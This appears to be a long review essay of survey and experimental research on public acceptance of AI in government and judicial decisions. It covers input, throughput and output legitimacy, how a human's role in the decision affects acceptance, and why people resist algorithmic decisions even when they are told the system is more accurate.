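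- **Output legitimacy** depends on how good the result is, such as whether a policy solves the problem it was meant to solve.

Suppose a council has to divide its money between road repairs and a library. Its budget has input legitimacy if residents elected the councillors and could speak at the meeting. It has throughput legitimacy if the council published its reasons and auditors could inspect the accounts. It gains output legitimacy later, if the roads are smooth or the library is full. An AI might produce an excellent budget that lacks input and throughput legitimacy, because residents didn't choose the data and couldn't follow the method.

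This helps to explain the Global Dialogues results. The question of whether AI could make better decisions than representatives is mostly about the quality of the decisions. Letting AI decide on people's behalf also affects who has a say and who has to give reasons, so a person who expects good decisions from AI can still refuse to let it decide.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured the three kinds of legitimacy separately in an online experiment with 572 people. The experiment covered three ways to distribute the European Union's annual budget: EU politicians decide alone, an AI system decides alone, or politicians choose among the system's suggestions. Participants considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, the most democratic. They rated the quality of the process and the results no differently when politicians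 had AI suggestions. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

Starke and Lünich had predicted that AI suggestions would make the process seem less legitimate, since people find such systems hard to understand. The experiment did not confirm this, although with 572 participants it could have missed a small difference. The suggestions did reduce input legitimacy, even though politicians still made the choice. One possible reason is that whoever writes the list of options already decides part of the budget. If the system never suggests more money for farm research, politicians who choose only from its list cannot provide it.

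The experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, and few participants could have clearly pictured the system they were judging. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) reports three newer British studies that compared AI with politicians, citizens and human experts. People did not want to exclude AI entirely, but they wanted it to have considerably less weight in decisions than any of these groups, and preferred it to give advice rather than decide by itself.

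The British respondents also thought AI contributed less to the legitimacy of a decision than the humans did. Like human experts, AI contributed mainly output legitimacy. People seem to see it as an expert adviser, valuable for its results but with no claim to represent them. A road engineer, for example, can tell the council which bridge will fail first, but she has not been elected to decide whether the bridge matters more than the library.

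Haesevoets and colleagues also found that people considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. If everyone wants the council to repair the most dangerous potholes first, they can disagree only about which potholes are most dangerous, and data can answer that. A dispute over how much to tax residents for the repairs is about values, like the one over the library.

### Do people prefer AI because they distrust politicians?

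People may judge AI by comparing it with the humans who would otherwise decide. If so, the chatbot scored high partly because people rate politicians poorly, and those who trust their government least should be the most willing to replace politicians with AI.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed people in the UK and Japan in November 2024. They asked how far people would support AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and "AI or robots" that take decisions for politicians. Their main analysis covers 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents. The same authors used the same surveys in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) to study support for AI in government offices. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely), with these averages:

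| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Only one average, for routine tasks in Japan, is above the middle of the scale. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible answer on AI making politicians' decisions, and almost half did so on AI only helping members of parliament. In both countries, people were slightly less favourable to AI helping members of parliament than to AI doing complex office work, so the political setting seems to matter as well as how much the AI decides. The word "robots" may have made the last option sound stranger than the others, which would exaggerate the final drop.

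The relationship with trust does not fit the explanation. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI make politicians' decisions. After adjusting for age, education, ideology and other factors, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.05 points more support, so a person with the highest trust would score about 0.3 points above a similar person with the lowest. In the UK, there was no significant relationship. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI that only helped members of parliament.

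The comparison between the countries doesn't support the explanation either. The British trusted their government less than the Japanese did, with an average of 2.85 against 3.36, yet they were much less willing to let AI replace politicians. This doesn't prove much, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Pickering and colleagues point to Japan's longer acceptance of robots and automation, for instance. They also cite a 2023 German study by König, in which people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics. Populists distrust political elites, so if distrust were enough, they should have welcomed an alternative.

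Trust in government may raise support for AI because the government would choose and run the system. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* describes interviews with 20 people about a prototype AI welfare service. Most reactions were positive, which the researchers attribute partly to the participants' high trust in their government. Someone who thinks ministers are dishonest has a reason to want AI to replace them, but also a reason to distrust any AI they buy. These effects could cancel out, which might be why trust made no clear difference in the UK. A survey that measures trust only once cannot separate the two effects.

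Perceived corruption would be a better test than trust in government of whether people compare AI with the human alternative. Trust in government depends on perceived competence and on whether one's own party is in power, as well as on honesty, while corruption gives people a specific reason to avoid a human decision. Suppose an official in one town expects £200 for every building permit. An applicant there wouldn't have to bribe a program, so she could prefer it even if she thinks it makes more mistakes. In a town with honest officials, she would gain nothing by switching.

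Pickering and colleagues did not ask about corruption, so their results cannot rule out this preference. The official who used to sell permits might now enter the data or control the appeals, and could charge for that, so the applicant would prefer the program only if she believed he had lost his influence over the result. And because she wants an existing rule applied honestly, we can infer little from her preference about whether she would let the program write the rule.

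Chatbots may score well on trust partly because people compare them with politicians, but this comparison does not make people want AI to govern. When Haesevoets and colleagues compared AI directly with politicians, people still gave the politicians more weight.

### Why distrust of politicians is not consent to AI rule

Participants in the Global Dialogues trust family doctors more than chatbots, and trust both more than elected representatives. This does not show that they want doctors or chatbots to govern them, since someone can trust a doctor with their health without agreeing to let the doctor set their taxes.

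Trusting a chatbot also differs from trusting an AI to decide for a community, because a chatbot usually tries to help the person asking. Carol might trust hers to act in her interests when she asks about her housing benefit, and her neighbour might trust his just as much. But if Carol wants the library kept open, her neighbour wants the road repaired, and the council can afford only one, an AI that allocates the council's money has to disappoint one of them. Trusting their own chatbots doesn't mean they have agreed to accept that AI's decision if they lose.

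Consent to a government also normally includes a way to withdraw it. Voters who dislike a council's budget can elect different councillors. They could not vote out an AI system, and whoever commissioned or built it would still control it. The 2025 Global Dialogues Index reports that 55% trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust AI companies, not far above the 28% who trusted elected officials in Round 4. If a company could change how the system decides, people would be giving power to an organisation they trust little more than the politicians it replaced.

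Many participants complain that nobody in politics listens to them. In Round 9, 48.7% said a main obstacle to taking part in community decisions was the belief that their opinion would make no difference. Rule by AI would not solve this problem, and could make it worse by removing the elections that give their views some effect. Using AI to give people useful information was far more popular, and 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a community decision would affect their household.

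Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) links the gap in trust to Albania, where the government appointed a chatbot named Diella as a minister. But that was an existing government's decision, and neither the 58% nor the 28% measures whether Albanians wanted it or would accept a ruling from Diella that went against them. In Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* (2025), Steve Pickering says that although AI may be fast, "democracy depends on consent."

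AI could still gain political influence in smaller steps, even though most people refuse to let it govern. In Round 9, 30.6% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with AI presenting them, though only 9.5% would let it attend a meeting in their place. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that handing over decisions could become the default. Even the popular household report could give AI some influence over a decision. If Carol's report lists the £40 a year she would save if the library closed but omits the free computers she uses to apply for jobs, she may vote to close it. She would still cast the vote herself, but whoever designed the report would have influenced it.

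## Does giving a human the final say make people accept the decision?

Telling people that humans still take part in an AI-aided decision can raise their trust in it. Naomi Aoki found this in an online experiment on AI-aided nursing-care plans, published in 2021 as *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*.

An experiment can test whether giving a human the final say makes people more likely to accept a decision. Researchers keep the decision the same, change only the human's role, and randomly assign people to the versions. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the human's role caused the difference. Polls cannot establish this, because someone who tells a pollster that she wants a human to decide may react the same way to an actual decision whether or not a human was involved.

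Aoki measured trust, and people can trust a process without accepting it. An assurance that humans are involved may also seem more important on its own than alongside an applicant's other concerns, such as whether the decision is right, what it costs and whether she can appeal. Researchers have to vary several of these features at once to learn how much human involvement matters compared with the others.

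### How much a human counts beside accuracy and cost

In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe two options as lists of features, set each feature at random, and ask people which option they prefer. One process might have an algorithm that is right 99% of the time, little human involvement and no right of appeal, while the other has a less accurate algorithm, more human involvement and a right of appeal. A single choice doesn't show which feature mattered to the respondent. But over thousands of choices, the processes with a lot of human involvement have about the same mix of accuracy, cost and appeal rights as the processes with none, so if people choose one group more often, human involvement must be the reason.

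Statisticians call this difference the average marginal component effect. For human involvement, it is the share of high-involvement processes that people chose minus the share of no-involvement processes they chose. People must pick one process from each pair, so the average share is always 50%. If they pick 52% of the processes with a lot of human involvement and 48% of those with none, the effect is 4 percentage points.

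Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Each respondent saw five pairs of Home Office processes for work visas and five pairs of council processes for parking permits, and chose one process from each pair. For the parking task, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to read either that permits depended on location, which left the council little discretion, or that they depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left it a lot.

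The table gives the effect of each change on how often people chose a process, in percentage points:

| Change in the process | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% human involvement instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| 75% human involvement instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal instead of an appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
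| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000 instead of £10 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Personal data not shared | not tested | +7 | +8 |

For visas, better accuracy produced more than four times the gain of 75% human involvement, and the right to appeal produced about twice the gain of human involvement. The 4-point gain for visas is also the only effect of human involvement that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When Horvath and colleagues asked how fair each process was, human involvement made even less difference.

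These comparisons depend on the values the researchers chose. If they had tested algorithms with 97% and 99% accuracy, accuracy would probably have mattered less. Some respondents also paid little attention, and only 479 passed all three attention checks. But random clicking weakens every effect in the table to a similar degree, so carelessness cannot explain why human involvement mattered so much less than accuracy.

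Where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people seemed to want only a little human involvement, but the evidence is too weak to support a general rule. A 25% human share made people 4 points more likely to choose an option, an effect that is not statistically significant at the 5% level and may be chance. Shares of 50% and 75% each made them 1 point more likely. A preference for so little human involvement would be surprising, since people in the Swiss survey were most reluctant to let AI make decisions that involve a lot of discretion. Perhaps people worry that an official who can weigh one family's need against another's will favour people he knows.

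Horvath and colleagues found little sign that human involvement makes a poor system more tolerable. An official could catch an inaccurate algorithm's mistakes, but there was little evidence that people valued human involvement more when the algorithm was 80% accurate than when it was 99% accurate. Human involvement also did not reliably offset high costs, data sharing or the lack of an appeal. The results include 66 combinations of human involvement with another feature. About three would be expected to pass the 5% significance threshold by chance, and only one did. In the parking task with little discretion, a £100 cost put people off about 7 points less when the human share was 75%, perhaps because they accept that staff cost money.

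Human involvement mattered more to some people than to others. Respondents who preferred dealing with an official to using an app chose 47% of the visa processes with no human involvement and 54% of those with the most. People who liked apps showed no preference for human involvement. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference.

The wording of the options limits what we can learn from this experiment about a human final judgement. Even the option with no human involvement mentioned an administrator, who processed the application while the algorithm made "100% of the decision". It is also unclear whether an official with a 25% share decides every fourth application or contributes a quarter of the score on each one. Either way, Carol would not know who could overrule the refusal of her housing benefit. A right of appeal comes closer to settling this, and people valued it much more,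 although participants were not told whether a human would hear the appeal.

### Deciding with advice or supervising the machine

People respond more strongly when they know exactly what the human does. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 people online and described a city that was looking for homes illegally let to tourists. Each participant saw one of two versions. In one, an AI system screened a reported address, and a civil servant then used his own judgement to decide whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the process was fully automated, and the AI system's output determined whether the warning was sent.

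Participants rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker more highly. The version they read accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings of its ability, 24% in ratings of its integrity and 18% in ratings of its benevolence, meaning its willingness to do good. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so even with a human in charge, people still tended to doubt that the decision-maker meant well.

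Differences in method could explain why this effect looks so much larger than the 4 points for visas. Yurrita and colleagues did not vary accuracy or cost, so their participants may have taken the civil servant's presence as a sign that the process was reliable. The British respondents were shown an accuracy figure and could judge reliability from that. Yurrita and colleagues' participants also answered questions about the decision-maker before they rated fairness, which reminded them whether a civil servant was involved.

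People who rated the decision-maker as more able and honest also rated the process as fairer. From this, Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human makes the process seem fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able and honest. Random assignment shows that the human's role raised the ratings of ability and fairness, but it doesn't show that one rating affected the other, because the researchers could not randomly assign how able participants thought the civil servant was. Some participants may have found the process fair first and then rated his ability to match.

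Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one of them their own, in which adding a human to an automated process made no significant difference to how fair people thought it was. The human had a weaker role in these experiments, supervising every AI decision in one and reviewing only cases where the AI system had low confidence in its output in the other. The researchers think people find a human who takes advice and then decides more convincing than one who supervises a machine that decides.

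This is plausible, since a supervisor can let the machine's decision stand by doing nothing. But the experiments also differed in their subjects and questions, so the human's role may not explain why their results differed. A proper test would randomly assign people to one of the two kinds of human role within a single experiment.

### Why 43 people at a kiosk showed no effect

Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, ran such a test with 43 people at a self-service kiosk for public administration. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a researcher secretly controls a machine that seems to work on its own. Each participant completed a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, applying for social housing. They did both under one of three arrangements: the AI decided alone, the AI decided under human supervision, or a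 human decided with the AI's advice.

Neither the arrangement nor the stakes significantly affected ratings of fairness or willingness to use the system. In interviews, however, participants valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They asked for a conversation before the decision to explain their circumstances, and another afterwards to make an appeal easier.

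The sample was too small to support firm conclusions from the ratings. With 43 people split across three arrangements, each group had about 14. A difference between two groups of that size must be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The gap in perceived benevolence in the holiday-rental experiment was about 0.9 standard deviations, and a study of this size would miss a gap that large more than a third of the time. It would have almost no chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for visas, which Horvath and colleagues estimated from nearly 20,000 descriptions of visa processes.

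The scenario may also have made the human's role hard to notice, since a participant at a kiosk sees a screen and any civil servant is somewhere else. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper, reports that participants often assumed the AI was in control even when a human had the final say. If this second-hand account is right, the three groups believed much the same thing about the process and had little reason to rate it differently. The summary also reports that people readily accepted AI alone for the identity card but wanted a human for the housing application, in which a father needed an extra room for his son's visits.

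Ratings and interviews also measure different things. A participant who rates a single arrangement has nothing to compare it with, whereas an interviewer who asks about human involvement brings the alternative to mind. In an earlier experiment by Nagtegaal, described by Yurrita and colleagues, people preferred a process that combined a human with an algorithm for complex decisions only when they saw the options side by side. Someone at the kiosk could therefore give an automated housing decision a decent score and still ask for a caseworker when interviewed.

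The small sample alone is enough to explain why no effect appeared, so the result is not evidence that the human's role makes no difference. The hidden human and the choice of measure may also have contributed. Researchers could separate these explanations by studying several hundred participants and asking them who they thought had made the decision.

The requests for a conversation fit an earlier experiment, *Did That AI Just Charge Me a Fine?* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2023), in which a kiosk either imposed a fine or waived it without human involvement. Participants did not generally oppose giving an AI system this discretion, and they viewed it more favourably when the kiosk held a dialogue with them first. People may therefore want a human partly for the chance to explain themselves. Other researchers have tested this possibility with court hearings.

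### What surveys add about trust in the human

Some surveys measure people's attitudes without changing anything about the decision. They can show which attitudes go together, but not which one causes the other.

*Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) uses answers from 3,915 people in a representative Dutch panel. On a seven-point scale, respondents tended to agree that more automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (an average of 4.82) and to disagree that it would be fairer (3.10). The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once, and found that people with more confidence in physicians were more likely to expect automated decisions to be helpful and fair.

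The relationship was weak. A person whose confidence in physicians was 1.55 points (one standard deviation) higher than that of an otherwise similar person would rate fairness only about 0.17 points higher. The survey also asked about a narrow kind of confidence, that physicians can tell AI-created content from human-created content. Westerbeek and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for meaningful oversight, but a doctor could recognise a machine-written diagnosis and still not notice that it is wrong, or notice the error and lack the authority to change the diagnosis.

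Westerbeek and colleagues conclude that trust in healthcare professionals drives these views more than trust in the technology does, but their data do not support so strong a claim. The model includes no measure of trust in the technology, and perceived helpfulness was more strongly linked to familiarity with AI than to confidence in physicians. The direction of causation is also unclear. Patients who trust doctors may think that doctors will keep AI in check, but people who expect AI to improve healthcare may also view the doctors who use it more favorably.

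Trust in machines is only weakly related to willingness to let them judge. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026), published in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*, examines "algority", the tendency to treat an algorithm's output as authoritative when one might otherwise consult a human expert. Its 610 respondents answered between November 2022 and January 2024. Recruitment began among computer science students in Milan and spread through their contacts, and more than 60% of the sample was under 26.

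Respondents who trusted automation more were more inclined to prefer an AI's judgement in a criminal case. The correlation was only 0.18, so trust in automation accounts for about 3% of the variation in their answers. People who attached more importance to authority were slightly less inclined to prefer the AI. The researchers describe their evidence as associative, and the results may not hold for the general public because the sample was mostly young and partly drawn from computer science courses. The researchers also did not vary what a human did in any scenario, so the study cannot show whether a human final say would have changed anyone's answer. It does suggest that persuading people to trust automation in general would do little to make them accept an AI judge.

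### Is it enough to mention a human?

If an assurance alone can raise trust, an institution could gain trust without changing its procedure. Carol's council could add a sentence to its refusal letters saying that an official has reviewed the claim. Some claimants would probably feel better about the refusal even if the official had never opened the file, and they could think they are better protected than they are.

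But other information can outweigh the human's presence. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment that compared government tasks done entirely by human officials with tasks in which AI only assisted, and varied how the AI's use was described. When the description stressed the practical benefits of AI in routine tasks, people trusted government more than when humans did everything. When it drew attention to the government's dependence on AI, or to whether people could contest or assess what the AI did, trust fell below the level for humans alone. A council may therefore gain little trust by telling Carol that an official was involved if she also learns that nobody can explain or reconsider the score.

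People also respond to having control themselves. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova report an online experiment in which 292 participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant for a prediction task. Some had to hand over the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation. Being able to adjust it made people more willing to use the algorithm, but it also made the resulting decisions less accurate. An official's right to change the result may reassure a parole applicant less, because the applicant doesn't have that control.

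A human role matters most in these experiments when the description makes clear that the human decides. Its effect also depends on what else people know. It made a difference of about 4 percentage points when British respondents could also see accuracy, cost and appeal rights, and more than a point on a seven-point scale when the main contrast was between a civil servant and a machine. In both cases, people were reading about other people's cases or hypothetical processes. Someone who has just lost her housing benefit may care more about having a human decide, or may care only about the money. Carol would probably be more willing to accept the decision if she had the name of the caseworker who decided her claim and a way to tell him about December than if she were only told that a human was in the loop.

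## Why do people object even when the AI is said to be more accurate?

Many people stop objecting to a machine's decision when a direct comparison shows that its record is better than a human's. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), described a boy with a damaged spinal cord. Surgery could save him from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Participants chose whether a doctor or a computer system named HealthComp should decide whether to operate. 7% chose HealthComp when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

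These participants could not choose a doctor who takes advice. Bigman and Gray offered that option to a separate group of 100 people, without giving success rates. In that group, 64 chose the doctor with HealthComp's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose HealthComp alone. Many of the 72% might have preferred an advised doctor. This may be one reason the result looks so different from that of the Global Dialogues, where most participants ruled out AI sentencing even if it were more accurate.

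The higher success rate also had no clear effect when each participant read about only one decision-maker. Everyone read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for HealthComp or the doctor to decide. HealthComp averaged 2.49 and the doctor 2.94, and neither was rated clearly higher when described as having a 95% success rate. An accuracy figure seems to persuade people when they can see what they would lose by choosing the human. If Carol's council writes that its system decides 97% of housing-benefit claims correctly, she still doesn't know how often caseworkers are right.

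Even in the direct comparison, 28% chose the doctor. In 100 such cases, his decisions would turn out badly 25 times and HealthComp's 5 times. Someone who still prefers the doctor either doubts those figures or has a reason other than accuracy.

### Doubts about the accuracy itself

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found signs that people doubt an algorithm's accuracy even when told it is high. In two experiments, American adults read a vignette in which a man named John Smith loses a case decided by either a human or an algorithm. The bail vignette described both judges and the algorithm as able to predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether he would flee or reoffend. Participants still rated the algorithm's procedure as less fair. An exploratory analysis linked this gap mainly to beliefs about how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was,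 and less to beliefs about whether it understood Smith or gave him a chance to speak.

People who read that an AI is accurate may therefore not believe it. The vignette gave them little reason to believe it, since it included no error rate or information about who had tested the algorithm. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap could shrink or disappear if people see figures showing that the algorithm does better. The surgery experiment supports this, but only for people who see both figures side by side.

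The analysis of beliefs is weaker evidence than the fairness gap, because the researchers could not randomly assign beliefs. A participant who disliked the idea of a robot judge might have rated it lower on accuracy as well as fairness.

### Machines that seem unable to think or feel

Bigman and Gray propose that people want anyone who makes a moral decision to have a mind. In their parole study, 240 participants read about either a state committee of experts and community representatives or CompNet, a supercomputer used by government agencies. They rated how acceptable it was for the committee or CompNet to decide on parole, how well it could think (for example, plan and show foresight), and how well it could feel (for example, experience fear, compassion and guilt). All ratings ran from 1 to 5:

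| Rating | Committee | CompNet |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as the decision-maker | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Able to think | 3.88 | 2.73 |
| Able to feel | 3.70 | 1.20 |

Bigman and Gray then estimated how much of the 1.6-point gap in acceptability would disappear if people had seen the two minds as equally able to think and feel. The perceived difference in thinking accounted for about 0.8 points and the difference in feeling for about 0.2, leaving about 0.6 for other causes. People saw a much larger difference in feeling than in thinking, but doubts about thinking explained more of their objection.

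The relative effects of feeling and thinking varied with the decision. When a drone strike killed four children, feeling accounted for about 0.5 points of a 1.1-point gap and thinking for about 0.4. When the boy's operation succeeded, only thinking had a clear effect. Participants in that study rated HealthComp 0.7 points less acceptable than the doctor even though they knew the boy had recovered, so fear of a bad outcome cannot fully explain the lower rating.

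The "thinking" scale overlaps with the doubts about accuracy and thoroughness that Chen and colleagues found, since participants rated whether the decision-maker could think things through. A more capable AI might remove much of this objection. Participants in 2018 were judging a fictional supercomputer and rated, among other things, whether it could communicate with others. People who have since had long conversations with chatbots might score a machine higher.

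Giving a machine apparent feelings has been less successful. Bigman and Gray had some participants hear HealthComp claim to have emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it deny having any in a flat voice. The expressive voice raised the average rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may also unsettle people, cancelling out the benefit. They treat the study as inconclusive, and a rating of 1.95 out of 5 means that few participants believed HealthComp had strong feelings.

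Newer research confirms that descriptions can change how much mind people see in an AI. In four experiments with 2,702 people, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) found that people attributed more thought and emotion to an AI when they read that it was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. Describing an AI as autonomous, or able to govern itself, made people feel more threatened than describing it as sentient did. The experiments measured perceptions of AI and views on policy, so they don't show whether people would accept more decisions from an AI that seemed sentient.

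People may also object because of the moral views they expect a machine to hold. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), report that people expect AI moral advisors to favour whatever produces the most good overall, even at one person's expense, and distrust advisors who reason this way. A parole applicant could reasonably fear a decision-maker who would keep him in prison for everyone else's benefit.

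An AI's moral reasoning may still influence people when they make the decision themselves. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Russian bank Sberbank gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some heard answers from a supposed AI secretly controlled by a researcher, and others from a group of actors. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.56 when the AI gave only answers, 1.23 when it added a sentence or two of reasons, and 1.12 with the human group. However, the dilemmas were hypothetical, and no participant had to accept a decision by the AI.

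### Fear of being treated like everyone else

Longoni and colleagues, who studied medical AI in 2019, proposed that people fear an algorithm will ignore their particular circumstances. Newman, Fast and Harmon proposed a related explanation in 2020, that people feel an algorithm reduces them to numbers. The two complaints have different remedies. If Carol objects that the council's system missed the double shifts in December, the council could add a question about unusual months, but that will not help if she objects to having her life turned into a score at all.

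Both complaints appear in the written answers that Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, collected from 777 Americans between April and August 2025. Each participant considered one of four scenarios and rated how acceptable it was for a human, and for an automated system, to make the assessment. The scenarios were a medical insurer estimating the risk of heart disease, an employer judging whether an applicant would be a bad fit, a prison-sentencing decision based on the risk of reoffending, and a mortgage lender estimating the risk of default. The table gives the share who found each option at least somewhat acceptable:

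| Scenario | Human | Automated system | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% | 31.5 |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% | 26.3 |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% | 12.8 |
| Medical insurance | 49.0% | 48.0% | 1.0 |

Participants preferred the human in every scenario except insurance, where the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than half accepted a human assessment for insurance, so they may have disliked the idea of charging people more for a weak heart, whoever does the calculation. Participants also expressed some confidence in machines for this task. One wrote that a system might find patterns in their health that a doctor would miss. Some worried that insurance staff would face pressure to meet quotas, but participants raised the same worry about mortgage staff, whom they clearly preferred to the automated system.

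The low acceptance of human decisions in the sentencing scenario probably has a different cause. A company made the decision in all four scenarios, and many people who would accept a judge may not want a company's employees to decide how long someone stays in prison. The small gap between AI and humans for sentencing is therefore a poor guide to how people compare AI with real courts.

Those who favoured humans often wrote about facts the data would leave out. In the mortgage scenario, one participant mentioned young adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may be reliable but have no long credit history. In the prison scenario, another wrote, "People can change, and patterns can be broken." Participants also thought an interviewer could notice social skills that do not appear on a CV. More data would not resolve some objections, such as the view that "any final decision made by a machine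 is a bad decision".

The same people saw problems with human decisions, including racial bias, favouritism towards applicants from similar backgrounds, and an employee's bad mood. They valued automated systems for their speed and apparent freedom from emotion. When they had to trade accuracy against equal treatment, most chose the options that favoured accuracy, including 80% in the prison scenario and 68% in the hiring scenario, where the share was lowest. The bias in these questions was a preference for brunettes, which may have seemed less serious than racial discrimination. Still, the answers suggest that indifference to accuracy is unlikely to be why people prefer human decisions. Bosri and colleagues note that participants regarded unfair outcomes as failures of accuracy.

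Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that this fear is partly about missing facts. Whether people thought the decision-maker had considered everything relevant explained more of the fairness gap than whether they thought the decision-maker understood John's perspective. A machine that collects better information could satisfy someone who mainly wants a thorough decision.

### Human tasks and mechanical tasks

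Lee argued in 2018 that people's reactions depend on whether they think a task needs human or mechanical skill. Castelo and co-authors made a similar case in 2019. Chen and colleagues quote them as reporting that people trusted algorithms more when researchers emphasised the quantitative approach to a task. Hiring might therefore seem more suitable for a machine if an employer described it as predicting sales figures than as finding someone the team will like.

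The court experiments partly test whether the type of task matters. In the first, participants read about one of three cases: a refund for a camera that might have a smudged lens, bail before a trial, or the sentence for a robber whose victim died of a heart attack. The refund depends on a physical fact, while the sentence requires a judgement of the robber's character and blame. If the type of task matters, people should object more to an algorithm that sets the sentence. On a seven-point scale, the fairness gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence.

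The gaps grow in the expected direction, but the differences between them are small enough to be chance. With 1,645 usable answers spread over three disputes, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.65 points between two gaps. The sentencing decision also involved much higher stakes than a $2,500 camera, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of the type of skill.

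Stronger evidence supports a distinction between making a moral judgement and applying an existing rule. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), people in five studies evaluated AI more positively than humans when its role was to uphold moral rules that somebody else had set. One example is checking a clothing firm's suppliers against an agreed ban on child labour. Participants preferred the AI because they thought it had no ulterior motives, whereas a human inspector might want to protect a profitable supplier.

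Machines' lack of a mind does not always explain why people object to them in moral matters, because in these studies the lack of human desires was an advantage. Carol could welcome a machine that checks her average income against the limit and still refuse to let it judge whether December was untypical.

### A hearing before a machine

People might also prefer human judges because they want someone to listen. Chen and colleagues tested this by randomly varying three features of John's case: whether a human or an algorithm decided it, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was interpretable or too complex to describe simply. In an algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm evaluated his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could see how much each factor mattered.

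The first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants. The second, in March 2021, had 5,086 and used only the bail case. Each feature changed the average fairness rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, as follows:

| Change in the procedure | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable decision instead of an uninterpretable one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

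In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raise an AI judge's fairness rating by about 0.58 points, so people would rate it about as fair as a human judge who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But a human judge gains about as much from the same improvements, so one who offers both would still be rated more than half a point fairer than an AI judge that does the same.

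A hearing raised participants' ratings of both the human judge and the algorithm, with no clear difference between the two increases in a sample large enough to detect a moderate one. If participants had cared only about a human listener, it would have raised only the human judge's rating. They therefore valued a hearing even before an algorithm, but the wish to be heard explains little of the preference for human judges. A litigant who has to plead with a screen may feel differently from someone who reads about John doing so, and about a fifth of participants misremembered whether he had a hearing.

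Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with AI assistance. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a 2026 press release about the study, some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. Confidence that the process was reliable was higher among people who received an explanation (4.22 versus 2.82 on a seven-point scale), as was emotional confidence in the process (3.60 versus 2.72).

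People's average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked, and 4.33 when its recommendation was explained. Even with an explanation, people on average still leaned towards appealing. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling that the court respected them, though the study could not randomly assign that feeling.

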